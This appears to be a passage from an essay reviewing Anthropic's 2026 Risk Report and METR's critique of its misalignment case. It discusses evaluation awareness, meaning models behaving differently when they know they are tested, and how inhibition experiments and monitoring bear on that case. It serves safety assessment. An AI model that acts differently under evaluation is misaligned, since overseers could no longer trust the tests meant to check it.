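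Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows where such an investigation fits. One of its main claims is that severe, undetected misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely. Anthropic supports this with four arguments. Three concern experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, and the training of the models in question. The fourth relies on tests of the models' alignment. Evidence from inhibition matters mainly for this fourth argument, because it helps show how far those tests can be trusted. Anthropic acknowledges, as a limitation of its case, that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

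*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gives METR's best guess that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July 2026. METR attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities, and less to safeguards and alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

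The review was relatively lightweight, and METR based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing. Jurkovic and colleagues say the process did not change their conclusions. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggests.

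If the risk is considered low mainly because the models have limited ability, suppressing evaluation awareness currently does little to strengthen or weaken the case. METR could accept the same conclusion without the experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. That will change as models become more capable, because Anthropic will have to rely more on evidence that they are well aligned. An inhibition test could provide some of that evidence only if it used enough prompts to detect a small effect, and if researchers had shown that it detects dependence on evaluation awareness in models known to have it.
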